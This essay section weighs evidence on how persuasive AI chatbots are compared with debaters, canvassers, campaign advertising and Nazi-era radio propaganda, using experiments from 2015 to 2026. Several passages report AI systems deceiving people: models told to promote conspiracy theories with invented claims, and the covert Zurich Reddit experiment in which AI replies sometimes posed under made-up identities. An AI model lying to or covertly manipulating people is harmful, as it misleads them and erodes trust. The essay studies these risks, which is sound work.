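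Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words helped because they contained more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. The restriction also lowered participants' ratings most for argument strength and how much they had learned, and less for enjoyment and feeling understood.

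An earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, supports the same conclusion. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. The study included no human persuaders because the researchers wanted to learn what makes an AI persuasive. They randomly assigned the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than only telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

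Giving the model details about the person it was talking to, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. This is some evidence against the idea that an AI would persuade people by finding each person's hidden weakness, although a short questionnaire reveals much less than months of private conversation would.

A model's size affected its persuasiveness more than the use of personal details did, but less than training after the initial stage. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points. A developer could therefore make a model more persuasive without waiting for a bigger one.

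The claims did not have to be true to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. In the 19-model study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, cautions in *How do AI models persuade?* that this does not mean false claims are more persuasive than true ones. Models may become less accurate because they run out of reliable facts when pushed to produce more.

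An AI that is free to invent things may have more arguments to use. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, tested this with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models that were allowed to lie raised belief in the theories substantially when told to promote them and lowered it substantially when told to debunk them. Debunking was not consistently more effective than promoting. Models told to use only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies.

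Some of the AI's lead may have nothing to do with its arguments. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person, but participants could guess from a 300-word reply that arrived in a second. They rated the slower, briefer AI as more human-like, so it may have been less persuasive partly because they were more willing to argue with it. But reluctance to argue with a machine cannot explain why the number of claims also predicted which human groups did best.

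### Whether writing more is a superhuman skill

One argument for counting an advantage in speed and length as superhuman persuasion is that persuasion is judged by results. A chess program's victories count even though it examines more positions than its opponent. In the newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls the results definitive and the limits on speed and length "artificial constraints". The advantage also comes from responding to the person, not only from quantity. In the 19-model study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message that GPT-4o had written in advance. To have that effect, the AI has to produce a large amount of material that answers what the person has just said, which a human handing out prewritten material cannot do.

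The case against calling the AI superhuman is that, message for message, it was no better than the best humans in the experiment. It did not appear to understand people more deeply or to know persuasive wording that those humans had missed. Some of its lead may also come from the rules. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop people from using AI-written text, which also stopped them from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared themselves. A well-organised campaign would give its staff such paragraphs.

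The first answer seems right for a text conversation with a willing reader, because the AI changed more minds than any human group in the experiments. But the second answer is a better guide to how far that advantage extends. On a telephone call, both parties are limited to the speed of speech. A guard who closes the chat window after reading two messages never sees most of the AI's claims.

Making more claims would also add only a limited amount to an AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues' results fit a logarithmic curve, so each tripling of the number of claims adds the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37, roughly a tripling, added about 4 points. If the curve continued, another 4 points would take about 110 claims and perhaps 5,700 words. Reading that much at 240 words a minute would take 24 minutes without a break, while the whole conversation now lasts 14. An AI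 would have to improve in some other way to be overwhelmingly more persuasive than today's.

### Donations and lasting effects

For the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants chatted with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6 and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers had reason to think that presenting many facts would change opinions more than behaviour, so they told the AI to explain what a donation would concretely achieve.

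The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. More of the people who talked to the AI gave something, and those who gave also gave more.

Linch thinks that the researchers substantially overstate this result, because giving away part of a £1 bonus may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. AppcoUK's real donors gave an average of £36.50 each, out of their own money. The canvassers also had to type, whereas they usually persuade people by talking. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond changing stated opinions to getting people to give up a tiny amount of real money, but it does not show that a charity would raise three times as much by replacing its canvassers.

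In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants from all four experiments again, in a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and by then whether they had talked to the AI or to a canvasser made no detectable difference.

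About a seventh of the AI's original effect therefore remained. Its persistence is some evidence that participants had not merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The decline fits the 19-model study, in which 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A vote or a signature can follow within days of the conversation, and it still counts if the person's opinion later drifts back. But an AI that needed people's continuing support would have to keep talking to them. Nobody has shown whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or weaken it. The quiz results of Liu and colleagues are slight evidence that they would weaken it, at least when the AI lies.

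### Persuaders that nobody has tested

Debaters and canvassers are experts, but few people would name them as the most persuasive people in the world. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. No religious leaders took part either, although founding or spreading a religion is among the greatest feats of persuasion on record.

The best individual persuaders use methods that are hard to reproduce in a 14-minute chat. A negotiator can offer a concession, and a politician can make a promise that people believe because the politician has the power to keep it. A preacher speaks to a congregation whose members watch one another respond. These methods depend partly on skill and partly on office, reputation or an existing following, which an AI would have to acquire before using them.

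All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Much real persuasion takes place between friends, relatives and colleagues, or between doctors and their patients. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI's lead over strangers may not extend to someone the listener already knows and trusts. Many people now talk to the same chatbot every week, and a long relationship could also make the AI more persuasive, but no experiment has compared such an AI with an old friend.

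The evidence that humans would recover their advantage face to face is weaker than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and in which skilled, non-judgmental listening over video added nothing. In their own experiments, most human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening, and they did no better than those who relied on facts. But these results concern strangers and mostly single encounters, so they do not show how persuasive a trusted person could be in the same room.

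### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView is the closest thing outside the laboratory to a test against skilled persuaders. Users of the forum award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous extended abstract, describes the experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers replied to 1,061 posts with text from GPT-4o and other models. For each post, their software generated 16 candidate replies, and another AI chose the best in a knockout tournament.

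Replies that used only the post itself earned a delta 17% of the time, compared with 18% for replies that also used the post author's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which an AI had guessed from their earlier posts. The small difference agrees with the laboratory finding that basic personal details add little to persuasion. Replies from a third model, trained to imitate successful comments on the forum, earned a delta only 9% of the time.

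Human replies earned a delta about 3% of the time, which is a weak standard because many of the people replying were hardly trying. The researchers therefore also compared the personalised AI with experienced users who had each earned at least 30 deltas, and it did better than 98% of them.

The experiment was more realistic than laboratory studies because the posters had real opinions and nobody was paying them to read the replies. But a delta may mark only a small change of view. The researchers also discarded more than half of the posts because they had since been deleted. If posters who had changed their minds were more or less likely than others to delete a post, the success rates are wrong. The abstract also does not separate the replies in which the AI invented an identity from the rest, so readers cannot tell how much the lying helped.

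The forum's users had not agreed to the experiment. Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), quoted information scientist Casey Fiesler calling it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are talking to other people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone.

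The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. They said that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university considered the risks minimal and the findings valuable. These arguments do not answer the objection about consent. As the bioethicist Samia Hurst explained in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), study participants provide a service, and researchers have to inform them even of low risks.

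Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers did not adopt changes the university's ethics committee had recommended. The lead researcher received a formal warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the researchers then decided not to publish their results.

### Why Forethought's estimate is lower

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that leading AI systems out-persuade expert humans in text-based conversation, and they added "in text-based dialogue" to the title when they revised the paper. Within that limit, the conclusion is well supported. The AI beat every human group on all ten policy issues, and the result held in nearly all the participant subgroups they examined.

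Linch, writing for Forethought in October 2026, placed AI below the median professional. Linch would expect AI at or above that level to be more widely used for persuasion outside the laboratory and to have more visible effects there. Linch also thought experiments might understate AI's ability, because academic studies tend to use outdated models and researchers cannot, for ethical and practical reasons, bring out everything a model can do.

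In December, Linch still rated AI's real-world persuasion below the professional level, partly because of how different occupations were adopting it. Software engineers took up AI very quickly once it could do much of their work, but Linch sees people in occupations that depend on persuasion adopting it only as fast as other office workers. Tadepalli similarly argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to these models, so the results should be visible by now.

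The two conclusions are compatible because they cover different situations. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion in people who had already agreed to read. Linch's real-world estimate also covers long relationships, social engineering and movement building, which the experiments did not test.

However, the uptake of AI in sales is an uncertain guide to how persuasive it is. A sales department might avoid using AI because customers do not answer its messages, the law is unclear, or managers are slow to change. Simon thinks being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention. If Simon is right, a model could persuade better than any salesperson in the department and still sell very little, because few customers would stay in the conversation long enough to hear its case.

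## Comparison with advertising and political campaigns

Advertisers and political campaigns have advantages that the debaters who lost to AI did not. They can pay to reach people who never asked for their messages, repeat those messages, get data on who might be receptive, and use many messengers, from film stars to door-to-door volunteers. American advertisers spent $256 billion in 2019, $66 billion of it on television, according to industry figures in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021).

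An AI's effect per conversation is therefore a poor guide to whether it outdoes an industry. Two other measures are more useful:

Number persuaded = people targeted × reach × persuasive effect on those reached

Cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person ÷ persuasive effect

Suppose an advertisement costs 5 cents per viewer and persuades 1 viewer in 1,000, while a canvasser costs $10 per conversation and persuades 1 listener in 20. (These numbers are invented.) The canvasser is 50 times as persuasive, but persuading one person costs $200 by canvassing and $50 by advertising. If ten million people see the advertisement, it persuades 10,000 of them. The canvasser would need 200,000 conversations to persuade as many.

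By late 2026, AI had become more persuasive than campaign advertisements among people who were paying attention. It is uncertain whether AI persuades voters more cheaply. Campaigns that used it to talk to voters reached only a small fraction of them.

### How much campaigns and advertisements change minds

Much of the best evidence on how well the industry persuades people comes from elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. In a typical experiment, a real campaign mailed, phoned or visited randomly selected voters, and researchers compared their choices with those of voters it had not contacted.

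In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.55, so the true effect could easily be zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that contact persuades about 1 voter in 800, and they thought the evidence could support at most 1 in 175.

They suspected that face-to-face conversation might do better, and worked with Working America, which canvasses door to door. It first enrolled voters in an online survey covering many subjects, so that they would not connect the survey with the canvassing. Canvassers then gave a political pitch to a random half of the voters who answered the door and an unrelated message to the rest, and the voters later took another survey. With these studies included, the average effect of personal contact near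 a general election was 0.58 points, still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Poor canvassing does not explain the result, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary. Kalla and Broockman think the difference is due to party labels. By the end of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and have already heard the arguments that matter to them. Voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates in a primary or to decide on a ballot measure. Ballot measure campaigns moved votes by an average of 3.2 points.

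Campaigns can also change minds long before a general election, but the change seldom lasts. Television advertisements for the Texas governor Rick Perry raised his support by about 5 points, and the effect disappeared within a week. In another experiment, mail sent months before a state election raised support by 3 points, but the effect was no longer detectable in a later survey. The same mail sent close to election day had no detectable effect even at first.

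Kalla and Broockman measured only direct persuasion by contact and advertising. Candidates can still win votes by changing their positions, and campaigns can get more of their supporters to turn out.

These effects may be small because voters ignore the message. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, largely removed that problem by showing advertisements to people who had agreed to take a survey. During the 2016 presidential campaign they ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans and 49 real advertisements. Each week they randomly assigned some participants to watch a campaign advertisement and others one for car insurance.

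More than 90% of people assigned to view a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one, but the advertisements moved opinions of the candidates by an average of only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

An average like this could hide a few very effective advertisements or a group of very persuadable viewers. Coppock and colleagues looked for both and found little sign of either. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. This weakens the case that an AI could transform advertising by matching the right video to each viewer, although the experiments tested only advertisements made by people.

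Commercial advertising is harder to study because companies tend to advertise most where they already expect to sell the most. To address this, Shapiro and colleagues compared sales in the same stores when local television advertising was heavier or lighter, after allowing for prices, seasons and national trends. Exactly when an advertisement runs in a particular city is partly accidental, because companies buy as much as 80% of their television time well in advance, often in bulk.

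They did this for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods and reported each result as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales that follows a 1% change in advertising. The median was 0.014, so a typical brand that advertised 10% more would sell about 0.14% more. For two thirds of the brands, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

For more than 80% of the brands, an extra week's advertising cost more than it earned. Only about a third profited from their whole advertising schedule, although the estimates were uncertain enough that the true share could be higher. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that some managers wrongly believe their advertising works, perhaps because journals are more likely to publish large effects, and that others may fear for their careers if someone proves it doesn't.

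Exceeding the advertising industry's effect per person may therefore be a low bar. An AI that made the median brand's advertising twice as effective would raise that 0.14% to 0.28%. Its owners could make a lot of money but would have nothing close to control over shoppers. Matching the industry's total influence is much harder, because small effects add up when an advertiser can reach almost everyone.

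### Close contests and competing campaigns

Small effects can still decide who governs, as Coppock pointed out in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale University news release about the 2016 experiments. If four million people vote in a state and a campaign persuades 1 in 800 of them to switch from its opponent, it gains 5,000 votes and the opponent loses 5,000. The margin changes by 10,000 votes, and American elections are sometimes decided by fewer.

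Better-funded campaigns can also increase their effect by testing advertisements before buying airtime. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) found that persuasive advertisements are hard to predict and that experiments help identify them, but most of the benefit goes to campaigns with enough money to show the winning advertisement widely.

A persuader with a small effect can change the result of a contest only if it is already nearly tied. It may decide which of two candidates wins when each has about half the vote, but it cannot get an unpopular third candidate elected or persuade a country to abolish elections. Such an AI could gain influence through close contests, but it would have to choose among outcomes that many people already supported.

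Another reply is that campaigns look weak because they cancel out. If each of two rivals could move voters by 5 points, there would be no net change, but if one stopped campaigning, the other would gain 5 points. An AI available to only one side would then have a far larger effect than campaigns usually appear to have. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern that contests now decided by human skill could come to depend on who has access to the most capable AI.

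But opposing campaigns cancelling each other out cannot fully explain the results of the field experiments. As Kalla and Broockman point out, the rival campaign did not know which voters were in the experiment, so it could not aim its replies only at the contacted voters. If contact worked well, those voters should have moved further than the control group, even with both sides campaigning. Most voters in the canvassing studies had also received no other persuasive visit, so the canvassers were mostly not repeating earlier visits.

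Competition probably matters in a less direct way. Kalla and Broockman cite experiments in which a message lost much or all of its effect once people had heard both sides. A voter who has spent months listening to rival candidates has already heard the best reply to most arguments. An AI with new arguments might do better for a while, until its opponents or the news media answered them.

The most encouraging result for a sophisticated campaign came from better targeting. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 election to find voters who responded to its canvassers, then concentrated on similar people. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting would have, according to Kalla and Broockman's *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017). Kalla and Broockman warn that exceptional results like this one could be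 flukes, and the method did not find persuadable groups everywhere. If the method is reliable, an AI could gain more by finding the right people to talk to than by improving what it says.

### AI against campaign advertisements

Researchers have tested conversational AI on voters in real election campaigns. Lin and colleagues published the main experiments in *Nature* in December 2025, alongside a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the AI to be respectful, keep to the facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

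The conversations moved people about 2 to 3 points towards the AI's candidate on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of that shift remained a month later. The candidate's opponents moved further than supporters. Likely Trump voters, for example, moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland also changed voters' preferences.

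Vargiu and Nai conclude that AI persuasion has much larger effects than political advertising, which shifts votes by less than one point. But an average move of 3 points on a preference scale does not mean that 3% of voters changed sides. The advertising figures also come from separate experiments with different participants. According to a *Nature* press release (2025), those who talked to the AI knew it would try to persuade them.

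Like human campaigns, the AI had less effect where party loyalty is strong. In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues tested it on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a question without party labels, and it moved opinions by more than 10 points. It had much less effect on the choice between Harris and Trump. Most of the impressive figures for AI come from experiments on policy opinions, and these may greatly exaggerate how much it can change votes for president.

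A fairer comparison tests the AI and the advertisement in the same experiment. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) did this with 10,417 people and two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one experiment, some participants talked to a chatbot about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees available to state residents. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of the increase remained five weeks later. It made no measurable difference whether the chatbot said it was a person or an AI.

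The second experiment used campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds and added transgender rights and the minimum wage as topics. The chatbot again did no better than the human persuaders.

Newer models were more persuasive than campaign messages in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which repeated the comparison in August 2025 with 12,988 people and four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's short video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised it by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. The advertisement failed to play in that part of the experiment, so the researchers estimated its effect by adjusting their earlier result to the new group of participants.

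The newer chatbots also wrote more, a median of 614 words per conversation compared with 281 in the earlier tests of advertisements. This could explain part of their improvement, since length and speed accounted for AI's lead over debaters. But Chen, Kalla and Le found no overall benefit from telling the models to concentrate on information, which made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT models less persuasive. The number of facts may matter less for some models than the debating experiments suggest.

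### The cost of a persuaded voter

A chatbot may persuade people better than an advertisement but still be less cost-effective if they are expensive to recruit. Chen, Kalla and colleagues were unusual in measuring this cost. They advertised on Meta's social networks for people willing to chat, first without payment and then offering $1 per conversation, and also priced conversations with paid survey-takers on Prolific. They assumed that each conversation would have the lasting 5-point effect from their first experiment, so persuading one voter would take 20 conversations.

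| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid volunteers from Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, volunteers from Meta offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

Running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all the rest of the money went on finding people and getting them to talk.

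The chatbot's apparent advantage depends heavily on the bottom row. Chen, Kalla and colleagues reasoned that people pay less attention to a video on YouTube than in an experiment, so its real effect must be smaller. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduced the advertisement's effect from 5 points to 0.05, but they made no reduction to the chatbot's effect.

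If the advertisement kept 14% of its experimental effect, the median answer, its lasting effect would be 0.7 points and each persuaded voter would cost about $7, far less than with any of the chatbots. It would match even the cheapest chatbot if it kept just over 2%. If the chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, their cost per persuaded voter would rise to between about $340 and $530.

There are reasons to treat chatbots and advertising differently. Someone typing replies to a chatbot is plainly paying attention, whereas someone shown an ad before a video may not be. Field experiments also find such small campaign effects that 1% is not absurdly low, and experts have often overestimated persuasion. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues noticed that the people they recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than those on Prolific, so the estimate for chatbots should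 be reduced somewhat too. Their estimate shows that chatbots could be cheaper than advertising, but its assumptions are too uneven to establish that they are.

Better models would lower the cost per persuaded voter only in proportion to their persuasiveness. If the 20.3-point effect on immigration faded at the same rate as the older 13-point effect, about 8 points would last and each persuaded voter would cost roughly $31 to $47. Nobody has measured how long the newer effect lasts.

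Buying more conversations is also harder than buying more advertising. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes if all of them took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation on Meta, only 73 wrote at least two messages in a conversation. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and produce about 21,000 votes even on the pessimistic 1% assumption, without anyone having to agree to a conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods.

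### The 2026 American midterm elections

Campaigns in the November 2026 midterms could use much better models. By late May, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) had identified at least $19.7 million spent on advertisements that campaigns had made or altered with AI. By early September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 such advertisements and put spending on them at just under $80 million. The researchers found the advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring, and warned that they were missing others.

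Two weeks after the election, Tadepalli put the final total at $187 million or more, with Republicans responsible for about 90%. For scale, spending on all political advertisements had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to another of the project's releases, *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026).

This spending provides little evidence about persuasion in conversation. Viewers watch or ignore an AI-generated video as they would any other, and it cannot answer their objections. The main saving may be on actors and film crews.

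Campaigns also used AI for jobs that involve no contact with voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republicans used a system called Aaru to simulate voters, poll them and predict how real ones would respond to an advertisement. Its users said it was much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. As campaigns adopt such tools, the campaign industry becomes a stronger baseline, and a contest between AI and the industry becomes harder to define.

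Text-message campaigns resemble the experiments more closely. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, thousands of voters talked with a chatbot from Convos, a company working for the group Defend Our Courts, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Wisconsin voters conversed with an AI chatbot*. But most people do not reply to such messages. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

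A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, gave a more favourable figure in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, saying that 5% to 10% of people respond. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. These figures could both be right if the firm texted each person several times. The firm has an interest in making its product sound effective.

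Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion failed in the midterms. Republicans bought most of the AI advertisements and lost heavily. If the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This argument is weak because nobody knows what would have happened without the advertisements. The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* explains that a candidate cannot run a second campaign as a control group. Republicans might have lost by more without AI. They were also defending an unpopular president while voters worried about the cost of living, and either factor could easily have outweighed the effect of some videos. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons unrelated to advertising.

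Campaigns usually have effects too small to detect against a polling error of four points. An AI campaign that moved voters by 0.2 points, for example, would not show up. The result is some evidence that AI advertising, at least as campaigns used it in 2026, could not swing a country by ten points. It can neither confirm nor rule out an effect large enough to decide a close race.

A campaign could measure its effect on votes by randomising which precincts receive its messages. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) did this with digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times. They compared the Democratic vote share in precincts that did and did not receive the advertisements, and found a small effect. A party could test a chatbot the same way by texting voters in a random half of its target precincts.

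### What a 1.7% reply rate does to a large effect

Until somebody runs that experiment, a rough calculation can combine the reply rate with the laboratory results. Suppose that a campaign texts one million people and 1.7% of them, or 17,000, talk to its AI. Suppose also that the conversations have the 12.9-point effect that AI had on policy opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which fell to 1.9 points after several months. The average shift across everyone the campaign targeted is

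immediately: 0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.22 points;
months later: 0.017 × 1.9 ≈ 0.03 points.

An AI that clearly out-persuades champion debaters thus has an average effect close to the 0.13 points in Kalla and Broockman's analysis. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the AI's concerns opinions about policy and Kalla and Broockman's concerns votes, but their similarity shows how much of the AI's advantage disappears when 98 people in 100 do not answer.

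The calculation generously assumes that people who reply are as persuadable as paid participants and read as much. A reply may say only "stop", and people who enjoy chatting with a campaign may already support it. If only the 10% to 20% of repliers who stayed for an hour count as having had a real conversation, the immediate shift falls to between 0.02 and 0.04 points.

The calculation also assumes that a vote is as easy to change as an opinion about policy. If the effect is 2 to 3 points, as in the American presidential experiment, instead of 12.9, the immediate shift is between 0.03 and 0.05 points. But the calculation could also understate the AI's effect, because it leaves out people who read the first text without replying and anyone whom the repliers go on to persuade. The immediate figure is the relevant one for texts sent in the last days before an election, if persuasion works at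 all that late.

Greater reach would change the result far more than any likely improvement in persuasiveness. The table keeps the two laboratory effects fixed and varies the share of people who engage.

| Share who engage | Average shift immediately (points) | Average shift months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, the reply rate in Tadepalli's example | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 10%, the top of Vector Political's range | 1.3 | 0.19 |
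| 15% | 1.9 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 12.9 | 1.9 |

At 1.7% reach, an AI twice as persuasive as today's would move the targeted population by 0.44 points. Today's AI at 10% reach would move it about three times as much. At full reach, the immediate shift would be about 59 times as large as at 1.7%, and would exceed any average effect of campaign contact that Kalla and Broockman found in general elections.

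The 15% row is for a different way of reaching an audience. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 Change Research survey of 1,892 registered voters, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. These people would come to the AI with a question, so nobody would have to buy their attention. Chen, Kalla and Le warn that anyone who gained control of a widely used chatbot could exploit this dependence for mass persuasion.

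Such a person would reach a more trusting audience, and for less money, than any campaign that relies on unsolicited texts. But 68% of the same voters expected to use news articles, and 62% expected to talk to friends, family or colleagues. A slanted chatbot would have to compete with these sources and with rival chatbots, unless whoever controlled it could also restrict the alternatives, as some governments do.

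## Comparison with state propaganda

Some governments can take rival broadcasters off the air, decide what children learn at school, and imprison people who object. When their propaganda seems to work, the messages themselves may be only a small part of the reason.

The table separates the parts of a propaganda apparatus. Most of the examples come from Nazi Germany and appear in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015). The schooling example comes from *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014), a study of the Rwandan genocide.

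| Component | Example | Could persuasive skill alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Hitler spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March 1933 election | Yes |
| Control of channels | The Nazis kept every party except their coalition partner off the radio | No |
| Censorship | They closed all independent newspapers | No |
| Schooling | Rwandan schools taught a history full of ethnic stereotypes | Partly: an AI could write the lessons but not make children attend |
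| Surveillance | Local party wardens reported people who listened to foreign stations | No |
| Punishment | The government arrested the Communist leaders | No |

An AI with only persuasive skill could match a state's messages. It could gain the state's other powers only by persuading the people who hold them, such as a minister or the owner of a television network, which would mean persuading a few people rather than a population.

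To measure the effect of messages alone, researchers have relied mostly on chance differences in geography. A hill may block a station's signal in one village but not in the next. If the villages are otherwise alike, any later difference in how people vote or behave must come from the broadcasts.

### German radio before and after Hitler took control

Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, said in 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without the radio. Adena and colleagues could test this because German radio first favoured the democratic Weimar government and then the Nazis. Until 1929, radio carried almost no politics. The Weimar government then began to broadcast political news in its own favour and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations and spoke on air 28 times in five weeks, up from four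 times in the previous ten years.

The researchers calculated the strength of the radio signal in 958 districts from the position and power of the transmitters. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with better and worse reception. In 1928, when radio was still apolitical, reception made no significant difference to the Nazi vote. This suggests that support for the Nazis did not already differ between districts with good and bad reception.

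Adena and colleagues estimate that radio cost the Nazis votes while it favoured the government. Without radio, the party would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of about 18.2%. By March 1933 the Nazis controlled the radio, and they won 43.9% instead of the 41.0% they would have won without it. That difference was about a quarter of their gain since the previous November.

The effect on people who listened was larger, since only a third of households had a radio even in 1934. Adena and colleagues estimate a "persuasion rate", the share of the audience who changed their behaviour because of the broadcasts. Assuming each radio subscription reached four voters, the rate was 9.8% for the Nazi campaign of 1933 and 36.8% for the government's campaign of 1930. They warn against comparing the two directly, because it is easier to talk voters out of supporting a party than into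 it. The Nazi campaign was also shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

Even 9.8% is far above Kalla and Broockman's estimate of 1 voter in 800 for American campaigns. But a German listener could hear Hitler several times a week, with no opponent on the air, whereas most American voters in those experiments received a single visit or a few letters. The Nazis were also attacking opponents' meetings and arresting Communists at the time. Because they did this in districts with and without good reception, comparing those districts removes the direct effect of the terror, but it cannot show how well the same speeches would have worked in a free country.

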